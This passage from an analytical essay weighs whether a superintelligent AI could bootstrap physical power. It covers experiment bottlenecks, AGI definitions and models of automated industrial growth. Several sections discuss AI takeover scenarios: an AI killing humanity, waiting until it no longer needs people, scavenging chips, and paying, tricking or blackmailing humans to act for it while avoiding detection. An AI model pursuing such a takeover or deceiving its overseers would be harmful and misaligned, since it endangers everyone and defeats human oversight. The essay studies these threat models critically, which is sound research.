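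Better theory can reduce both the error and the amount of computation. Nagai, Iwase and Shinagawa (2026), in *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost*, describe a correction that typically adds only 20 to 40 per cent to the computation needed for a fast calculation. They tested it on eleven halide perovskites, a family of solar-cell materials whose atoms move about a great deal at room temperature. When they averaged over simulated snapshots of this motion, the calculated band gaps differed from the measured ones by 0.05 electronvolts on average, but when they used perfectly regular crystals, the gaps were 0.5 to 1.1 electronvolts too small. A substance's formula is therefore not enough to predict its band gap, which also depends on the condition of the actual piece of material.

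The average error over 454 crystals of many kinds was 0.44 electronvolts, and a few results were badly wrong. For copper indium selenide, another solar-cell material, one version of the calculation gave a gap of 0.02 electronvolts, against a measured value of 1.04. The fast calculation had given almost no gap, and the correction cannot restore a missing one. Nagai and colleagues got 0.78 when they started from a better calculation. Without the measurement, it would have been harder to know which result to believe.

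These are limits of present methods, and a superintelligence might invent much better ones. Calculations can already correct experiments in some cases. Großmann and colleagues found their best method accurate enough to expose doubtful measurements. Yudkowsky points to protein folding, which critics once thought might defeat even a superintelligence, and which AI systems now predict well. But the best-known of those systems, AlphaFold 2, learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had determined experimentally over half a century. Its success shows how much an AI can learn from old experiments, though there may be no comparable data for machine parts that nobody has ever built.

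Other predictions are difficult because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. An engineer can often manage without the forecast by correcting each deviation as it appears, as a pilot does in gusty wind. But this requires sensors and quick feedback, so it again depends on the agent's interface.

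### A hundred weeks of experiments

If a project needs a hundred week-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, the project takes nearly two years however fast the researcher thinks. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers a world in which machines do almost all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben expects access to the physical world to become one of the main limits on science. Particle accelerators have limited beam time, specimens need preparation, and a facility may require a safety review before anyone switches on an instrument.

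Mathematics shows how fast research can go without these delays. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of the model's results in October 2026. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by one of the company's commercial systems.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models the effect of intelligence on research. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r would lead to progress. With probability β the agent picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random, so the chance that a given test succeeds is

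π = β + (1 − β)r.

A more intelligent agent has a higher β. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent of its tests and one with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91 per cent, so the second makes progress 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this speed advantage rises towards a limit of 9, the ratio of the two β values. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 9 units of time when each test took one unit and about 900 when each test took 100.

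The model is a clear statement of the objection, but it assumes much of what it appears to show. In the model, every test takes the same time no matter who designs it, and the agent runs only one at a time. The ninefold limit also depends on the β chosen for the less intelligent agent. If human researchers had a β of 0.001, the limit would be 900-fold, and nobody knows the right value.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because even very intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that thinking can replace much of the testing. An AI might find the answer in existing data or think of a quicker test. It could run many experiments at once, combine several into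 one and disentangle the results afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

A puzzle shows how much time this can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds dissolves a certain glue, and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one at a time could take almost twenty years. But a chemist can number them from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. A mixture dissolves the glue only if it contains the right compound, so the ten results give the ten digits of that compound's number. The chemist can run all ten tests in the same week.

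This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another and the chemist already has all of them. Clever design can also reduce the number of tests only so far. Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin* that each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, no scheme can reliably find the right one with fewer than ten yes-or-no results. An instrument that returns a detailed picture supplies many more bits per test, but someone must build it first.

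Bootstrapping limits how many tests can run in parallel, because some experiments can't be run until a new tool exists. Suppose that an AI needs ten generations of tools, and that each generation takes twelve weeks to build and one week to test, with that generation's tests run in parallel. The total is 130 weeks. If the AI could predict every result and skip the tests, it would still need 120 weeks.

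Yudkowsky and Soares's own historical example fits this pattern. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. It still took thirteen years, some of which went into developing those methods. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) accepts that such techniques could bring very large speed-ups but doubts that they would make it easy to invent microscopic self-copying factories, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that showing that something is physically possible does not prove that engineers can do it.

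On balance, the reply refutes the idea that an AI must do as many experiments as people would, but it does not show that an AI could finish in weeks. If people resist, Yudkowsky's claim that bootstrapping would be easy holds only if the AI could work nearly that fast.

### Power stations and chip factories

Even an AI with excellent designs would run on machines that people maintain. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objects that an AI that did this to a society like ours would probably kill itself too. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence,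 with a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how only in their engineers' heads.

An AI might learn to do all this itself, but it could not be confident of success until it had tried. AI Impacts points out that such a trial would be much easier to detect than a lie about the AI's intentions. A semiconductor factory, for example, needs land, electricity and deliveries, which people could notice.

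One reply is that the AI could replace the supply chain gradually. With a few robots and some solar panels, it could scavenge parts from an abandoned civilisation while it learned to make new ones. How long the scavenged chips would last depends on how much computing the AI needs. Suppose it has a million chips and each lasts six years in use. If it needs all of them to think and control its robots, it has about six years. If it needs only 10,000 at a time, it could store the rest and use them in 100 successive batches, which would last 600 years if stored chips do not deteriorate. People who think that human-level intelligence needs few chips therefore find this reply much more convincing than those who think it needs a data centre.

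The AI would also have to keep enough robots working, and a robot assembled from salvaged car parts may be clumsier than the one that built it. A careful AI with long-term goals would have good reason to wait until it no longer needed people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI systems that have reached this point self-sufficient. While it waited, the AI would have to leave people alive and the power stations running, unlike in the sudden catastrophe in *AGI Ruin*. Waiting would also give people time to notice something wrong. But a commenter beneath the AI Impacts post complains that the post overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious ways to reduce them.

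### People as effectors

The simplest way for an AI to do physical work is to get people to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could pay people, trick them, blackmail them or just ask, and compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit them. AI Frontiers repeats another of the book's examples, an AI with an account on the social network X that asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. These cases show that people will take an AI's side or give it money, but in neither did an AI direct a long and difficult construction project.

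Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that an AI would not need to be superintelligent to gain a great deal from human help. It assumes an AI that can do anything a remote worker can. It estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money and find human allies to rent property and servers for them. The estimated number of copies depends on forecasts of computing costs that could be far off, but the argument would still work with a much smaller number.

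People are unusually good effectors, because a hired engineer already has dexterous hands, years of training, and access to tools and suppliers. An AI can also use people without recruiting them. AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to persuade everyone whose skills the AI depends on, because there are so many of them, spread across the world. But most of them would not need persuading. A power-station operator keeps the turbines running for every customer who pays, and has no reason to ask what a particular customer is planning.

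This is a good answer to how an AI without a body could affect the world, but it does not give the AI the independence that Yudkowsky claims for it. An AI that works through people still depends on them. They may misunderstand its instructions, ask for more money, or call the police when they realise what they are helping to build. As more of them learn what the project is for, it becomes more likely that one will object.

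The world would also be better able to resist the AI than it was in 2022. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would one day seize power abruptly, but very little chance that the first serious danger would be a single system armed with molecular machinery. He expected that weaker systems would by then have either done enormous harm in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research. Kraus adds that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

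### Losing control slowly

An AI might never have to overpower anyone to get effectors if people willingly provide them. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* lists things a superintelligence might want from humanity, such as more chips, memory, electricity and rare minerals, and notes that people already work long hours to provide them. They do it for profit and convenience, so no AI has to deceive or threaten them.

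*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) builds on this to describe how people could lose control without a sudden takeover. In its milder version, the share of income that people earn by working falls gradually towards zero. They may still live well on investments or government payments, and the economy may appear to thrive. But AI systems make more and more of the decisions, until nearly all economic activity could serve purposes that have little to do with people.

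This account avoids several difficulties with Yudkowsky's. The AI systems need no secret laboratory, and they can take decades over their experiments because people are paying for them. But it makes its own assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while human influence declines. A long economic slump, a war or a change in the law could break that pattern, and a slow process leaves more time for such events.

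If the pattern did continue, the visibility that AI Impacts counts on would offer less protection. A company that automates a chip factory announces it to investors, and each such factory slightly reduces the dependence on people that would make killing everyone suicidal for an AI. People could see this happening and still see no reason to stop it, since each step would make somebody money.

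## 2023 to 2026: Whether definitions of AGI should include physical work

Anyone who asks what an AGI could do with a single effector has to decide whether a system with no effectors can be an AGI. If the definition includes physical skill, every AGI has some from the start, which leaves less of the bootstrapping claim to prove. The forum commenters of 2014 used starships as their example when they argued about this, but since 2023 researchers have mostly used kitchens and robot arms.

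### A measure that ignores effectors

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any possible machine, whatever its senses, limbs or goals. They surveyed the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had used, and took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, this is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

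- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
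- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 has a weight of about a billionth. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

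In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the player should always guess 1, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change its guess. The player's only possible actions are guessing 0, 1 or 2, so it cannot snatch the coins.

Legg and Hutter fix a list like this, a finite set of symbols, before the agent starts. What each symbol does depends on the environment, so "up" might raise a crane in one and move a cursor in another. Their formula measures how well the agent chooses commands and treats its effectors as part of the environment, in terms of the control equation that separates commands from effectors. An agent can still use its fixed set of symbols to gain new capabilities within an environment, as a person can order a bulldozer using a keyboard with a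 hundred keys. But the score does not depend on which effectors the agent has actually been given.

Physical skill also carries little weight in the formula. A realistic workshop would probably take far more than 30 bits to describe, so an agent could fail in every such workshop and lose almost none of its score. Not everyone accepts these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, to justify the formula. With different weights, workshops could matter a great deal.

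Legg and Hutter also discuss an older definition of intelligence, "the capacity to acquire capacity", which sounds much like bootstrapping. They ask how soon an agent must acquire the new capacity. An agent that solves a problem immediately may just have experience, and one that takes a very long time may just have tried a vast number of solutions, so they care about how quickly an agent learns. If they are right, an AI that took as much time as it needed to reach the stars would not have shown much intelligence by doing so.

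### What the published definitions require

The term "AGI" originally had a more practical meaning than it does now. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that could take over wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how physical tasks later dropped out of the definition. Once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, people began to use "AGI" for mastery of cognitive tasks, and then for whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

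OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Because the charter says "most", a system that could do no physical work would meet the definition if it outperformed people at jobs with no physical component and those jobs made up more than half the value of all work. But many jobs mix both kinds of work, as when a nurse writes notes and changes dressings, and OpenAI gives no rule for counting them. Morris and colleagues suspected that the company did not mean to include robotics, since it had closed its robotics research division in 2021.

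OpenAI published the charter in 2018 and has kept its definition of AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, restates its mission without redefining AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts press reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft for a time used a very different test, which equated AGI with systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A system could have passed that test by selling only text. The companies later agreed that a panel of experts would verify any announcement of AGI, and they apparently dropped the clause in April 2026.

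Morris and colleagues say a "Competent AGI" must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They write that the ability to do physical tasks "increases a system's generality" but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite ...". They note that most earlier definitions concerned non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities seemed to lag behind. If the lag influenced their choice, it was a poor reason for leaving out physical tasks. Mitchell's history suggests that people had already dropped one hard requirement because machines kept failing it.

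*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57 per cent. The paper leaves out motor skills and touch because its subject is "the capabilities of the mind rather than the quality of its actuators". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author, had suggested in 2022 that an AGI should be able to cook in any kitchen.

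The theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues started from did not require them to leave out physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, including touch, the sense of the body's own movement, and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues also test a few outputs, including whether an AI's voice sounds natural and how quickly and accurately it can move a pointer on a screen, so their line between the mind and its actuators is not very sharp.

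Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by contrast, includes motor control. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on the 2023 levels, list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. One is "generation", the production of outputs, which includes motor control, defined as "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". They write that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They omit touch for now because they think its importance to intelligent behaviour is unclear, although they accept that it would be useful for cooking and manufacturing.

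Motor control may still count for very little, depending on how testers combine the scores. Burnell and colleagues divide the faculty of generation into text, audio, actions and thoughts, and divide actions into motor control, computer control and tool use. If testers weighted the parts equally at each level, motor control would account for one twelfth of the generation score. A system with no motor control could compensate by writing and speaking better than most people.

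They also recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, and admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. This matters for bootstrapping because, under the same rule, an AI could raise its measured intelligence by buying a robot arm, even if its mind didn't change.

### The case for requiring a body

Farming, mining, construction, manufacturing and haulage all involve moving heavy things. An AI that could do a farm's accounts but not bring in the harvest would leave most of the farm's work to people. Those who want AGI to mean an AI that can replace human labour regard such a system as narrow, even if it can do a wider range of tasks than a chess program.

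Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that an AI needs physical experience to think well. They define embodiment as engaging with an environment, which can be virtual, through senses and movement. For example, a robot cannot plan a route through a building unless it knows which routes are feasible, and that depends on its height and how much weight the floor can bear. They also consider language a poor substitute for the world it describes. Someone can explain why a banana is ripe enough to eat, but the explanation ultimately rests on people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm.

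Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the objection that obstacle avoidance and motor control belong to robotics rather than intelligence. They answer that the same reasoning could also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract planning. Early AI researchers worked on abstract planning for decades and found that they had left out much of what made the problems hard. Tan and Jaiswal conclude that most discerning researchers would not accept an AI as an AGI until it had successfully controlled a robot for a long time in surroundings that nobody had arranged for it.

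The point about planning shows that an AI needs knowledge of the physical world, but not that it must get this knowledge by moving. An architect, for example, knows how much weight a floor can bear from tables that other people compiled. Tan and Jaiswal also relied on the tendency of 2023 language models to invent facts and fail at common sense, but models have improved greatly since then without acquiring bodies.

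People who gain a sense late provide better evidence that experience matters. In 2011, researchers reported on five young people in India who had been blind from birth until surgeons gave them sight. Soon after surgery, they could not reliably pick out by eye an object they had just felt. Those the researchers retested later had improved, so they could make up for the missing experience.

### The case against

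A person's intelligence does not change when they lose the use of their limbs or get a motorised wheelchair. Psychologists have long tried to keep such physical differences from affecting their tests. Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, thought earlier tests relied too much on words and so underrated deaf people. He added non-verbal problems, including one that involves assembling an object from pieces. This made the test fairer to deaf people, but a paralysed person cannot do the assembly problem.

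The accident victim has already had years of physical experience, so a supporter of embodiment can argue that the body had already helped the mind develop. Children with some forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, are harder for that view to explain, because they never walk but generally do as well as other children on intelligence tests. They show that a mind can develop with very little movement, but because they can see, hear and feel, they don't show that it can develop without any contact with the world.

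Morris and colleagues accept that an AI may need a body to acquire some of its knowledge. That would make embodiment important to building an AGI, but not part of the definition of one.

The comparison with paralysis has a weakness, though. A surgeon whose hands are in plaster still knows how to operate, but an AI without a robot arm may also lack the skill to use one, and buying the arm would not supply that skill. A fair test would give the AI the controls of an unfamiliar machine and compare its progress over a week with a person's. This would test the AI's ability to learn control, which is arguably a mental ability, rather than whether it has a machine.

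### From remote work to robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks the dispute about definitions makes little practical difference. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of them would require spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning. An AI with those skills could run machinery if someone gave it actuators.

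Binder cites remotely operated machines as evidence that what robots lack is control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. These examples show convincingly that crude effectors can do skilled work under good control, but they do not show that an AI can supply that control, because the operators had each spent a lifetime using a body.

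The argument also depends on what counts as a remote job. If piloting a submersible from a ship counts, an AI that can do every remote job can by definition operate machines. If only office work counts, Binder is predicting how well office skills carry over to operating machines. Spatial reasoning probably carries over well. Real-time control is more doubtful, since an animator can spend a day on a movement that lasts two seconds.

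An AI could therefore be excellent at text and poor at control. One reason might be that it thinks too slowly. If a stick of length L with its weight at the top starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, then after a time t its lean is

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t√(g/L)),

where g is the strength of gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. For a stick one metre long, a lean of one degree becomes about 11 degrees after a second. An AI that took a second over each correction would drop it. If it responded in a twentieth of a second, the lean would have grown by only about 1 per cent.

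A slow AI that programs well could get around this by writing a small, fast program to balance the stick, as control engineers already do. The AI would then step in only when something unusual happened. That supports Binder's argument, because writing such a program is remote work. But nobody knows how to write all the rules by hand for threading a floppy cable through a machine. Binder notes that the robots that now fold laundry learned from recordings of people operating robots remotely. Their makers used the same training methods that work for text, but still needed physical data.

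So the AI might have to practise, and then its ability to keep learning would matter most. GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in 2025. A system with that gap would be a poor machine operator and a poor remote employee, since it would forget last week's corrections. It would not be the AI that Binder has in mind. His claim is plausible if it means that such an AI could learn to operate most machines, but less plausible if it means that the AI could operate them on its first day. Robot trials in 2025 and 2026 tested today's more limited systems.

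### One system, eight verdicts

Suppose a system can solve any written problem better than the best human expert, but it communicates only by text, cannot interpret images or sound, and has never controlled a machine. It would be an AGI under some of the definitions but not others.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Probably a very high score | Letters are as good as any other set of actions, and there is no pass mark |
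| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | It depends on how much valuable work people can do by text alone |
| The Microsoft contract, as Willison recounts it | Yes, if it could generate the profits | The original test concerned only money |
| Morris and colleagues | Probably yes | It needs to match skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and no physical ones |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Vision and hearing make up a fifth of the score, so it cannot exceed 80 per cent |
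| Burnell and colleagues | No | It would fall well behind people in perception |
| Tan and Jaiswal | No | It has not shown that it can cope with the real world |
| Binder | No | Many remote jobs require sight or hearing |

Four of the eight definitions exclude the system, three of them more because of its limited sight and hearing than because it lacks motor control. If engineers gave it human-level sight, hearing and speech, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to count it as an AGI, although it still could not lift a brick. Burnell and colleagues might also accept it if motor control counted for as little as a twelfth of one faculty. Tan and Jaiswal would still require it to run a robot. Even without these additions, though, the system could write to a machinist and offer to pay for a part.

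## 2025 and 2026: How fast automated industry could copy itself

The 1980 NASA team assumed that its lunar factory would copy itself in one year. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who study the effects of AI instead tried to calculate the copying time for an ordinary industrial economy on Earth in which AI systems and robots do all the work. Governments already record what industries buy from one another and how much equipment they own, so the calculation can start from real figures.

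### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as rough, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later than the similar loop in which AI improves AI, and to run more slowly at first. A company that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies immediately, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

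They divide the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

When AI directs human labour, people still do the physical work. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI watch the job and give advice, while other AI systems plan the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that better guidance would make workers about twice as productive, better organisation would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which they round to about ten.

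That is probably too high. Doubling the number of workers does not double output unless they also have more machines, and the gains from guidance and organisation overlap. The gap between good and average plants looks smaller in official US statistics, where a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. But even a doubling would matter for bootstrapping, because an AI could achieve it through advice alone.

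In the robot-factory stage, machines replace human manual labor. A group of factories must together be able to make everything in the group, but no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

One way to estimate how fast industry could copy itself is to compare what factories are worth with what they produce. In US manufacturing in 2022, buildings and machines were worth about 2.1 times the value the sector added that year, so the sector would take about two years to produce that much value. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night under expert AI control would cut this to a year or less.

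The other way is to work out how soon a humanoid robot pays for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as well as a person, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the manufacturer spreads it over many years of production. If manufacturers now spread that cost over ten years, but factories have to double every year, each year's robots must cover ten times as much of it. After allowing for this, and for AI taking over the office work behind the robot's price, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. They trust this method less, and elsewhere in the note they put the time at "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

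The nanotechnology stage would use very small machines, because small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the note takes days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could double theirs. These animals are weak evidence because they live on food made by other organisms. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that flies may be too simple a model for machines that have to rebuild a whole economy.

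They also extrapolate from learning curves, which describe how costs fall as production grows. By their estimate, 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far. If robots became cheaper with experience at the same rate as goods in general, the doubling time would fall from a year to about nine hours once there were that many. With the steepest curve they consider, it would fall to a few hundredths of a second. Nobody could build a robot in that time, so the curves can't be reliable over such a range.

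### The von Neumann growth rate

Von Neumann also worked out how fast an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. The calculation is easiest for an imaginary economy with a single good, which serves both as raw material and as machinery. It depends on three numbers:

- a is the amount of the good used up in making one unit of it.
- k is the amount of machinery needed to make one unit a year.
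- d is the share of the machinery that wears out each year.

Suppose the economy owns K units of machinery. It then makes K/k units a year. Production uses up a share a of these, and dK units replace worn-out machines. The rest becomes new machinery, so each year the stock grows by

(1 − a)K/k − dK.

Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − d.

If a is 0.5, k is 0.8 and d is 0.06, then g is 0.625 − 0.06, or about 0.57 a year. Growth compounds continuously because new machines start producing more machines as soon as they exist. The doubling time is therefore the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or about 1.2 years. With continuous compounding, the manufacturing figures for 2022 would give a doubling time of about 1.4 years instead of 2.1, before accounting for wear.

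The doubling time depends mainly on k. Halving k, for example by running each machine for twice as many hours, shortens it to seven months, whereas halving the rate of wear shortens it by only about three weeks.

With several goods, the proportions between industries also matter. Imagine an economy that makes steel and machines. Each machine contains 0.4 units of steel. Making one unit of steel a year takes two machines, making one machine a year takes one machine, and nothing wears out. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 40 units of steel, so it needs 80 machines in its steel mills and 100 in its machine works, or 180 in all. If all 100 new machines go into expansion, the growth rate is 100/180, or about 0.56 a year. The economy can grow this fast only if 80 of every 180 machines are in steel mills, because with more there it would make steel it could not use.

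For hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. A gives the goods that each industry uses up, D the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output. A computer finds the highest g at which some mix of positive outputs balances the equation, along with that mix.

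### Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Binder applied this method to 398 American industries. The numbers in A come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The entries are in dollars, but they follow physical quantities like tons of steel closely enough for Binder to forecast physical output instead of GDP.

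If labour were free and plants operated as they do now, g would be 0.61 a year, and the economy would double in 1.1 years. Binder then added the costs of replacing workers and several other corrections. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it. "Emergency hours" means running around the clock, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance.

| Growth rate per year | Plants used as now | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
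|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants somewhere between emergency hours and every hour of the week. This gives a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year before consumption, or doubling times of 14 to 9 months. The corrected range looks similar to the original 0.61 only because it assumes longer operating hours. At present hours, the same corrections reduce the rate to 0.45 and lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half.

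The American result is not unusual. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 industrial countries and excluded two because their data were poor. Results for the other 16 ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

The prices of robots and computers have little effect on the result because both are cheap compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that each robot needs enough computing to match a middling estimate of the human brain's computing power. Making both ten times as expensive lowers growth at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, and Binder agreed in a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially. Binder does not expect costs to stay that high for long,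 since the cost of running AI keeps falling.

### Ore, fuel and waiting

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Copper is the most serious case among the common metals. In 1900 miners typically dug ore that was 2 per cent copper, and today it is about 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have mined so far. Binder estimates that the ore would then fall to about 0.37 per cent copper, and that each ton of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. For an economy ten times as large, each ton would need 3.3 times as much.

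The poorer ores would together lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because metal mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is harder to replace. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the economy with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

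The economy could run on electricity instead, but it would grow more slowly. Assuming emergency hours and ignoring construction lags, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at costs projected for 2030. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

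The table above understates this cost. Binder doubled mining and fuel costs to account for both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but this lowers the rate only to 0.70. An economy that made the switch with these technologies would fall below the range of 0.59 to 0.95 unless it ran its plants for much longer hours. Binder later gave a more cautious estimate for this case, a doubling time closer to two years than one.

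Construction also takes time, and waiting costs more when everything else is growing quickly. Suppose that an economy would grow at a rate r if new equipment worked immediately, but that every piece takes L years to enter service. Equipment that starts work today comes from production L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). So

g = r × e^(−gL).

If r is 1 and the wait is half a year, g is about 0.70. Making the machinery ten times as productive raises r to 10 but g only to about 2.65, because the economy now spends most of each doubling waiting. Waiting also limits a very fast thinker in a laboratory.

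Large factories usually take one to two years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could finish most large factories in three to six months. Builders install some materials near the end, so those materials wait less than the full construction time. The rates in the table are based on average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

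Finally, people will want to consume some of what the machines make. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Its people would get richer at the same rate, so reinvesting half would require little sacrifice from them.

### The first doubling

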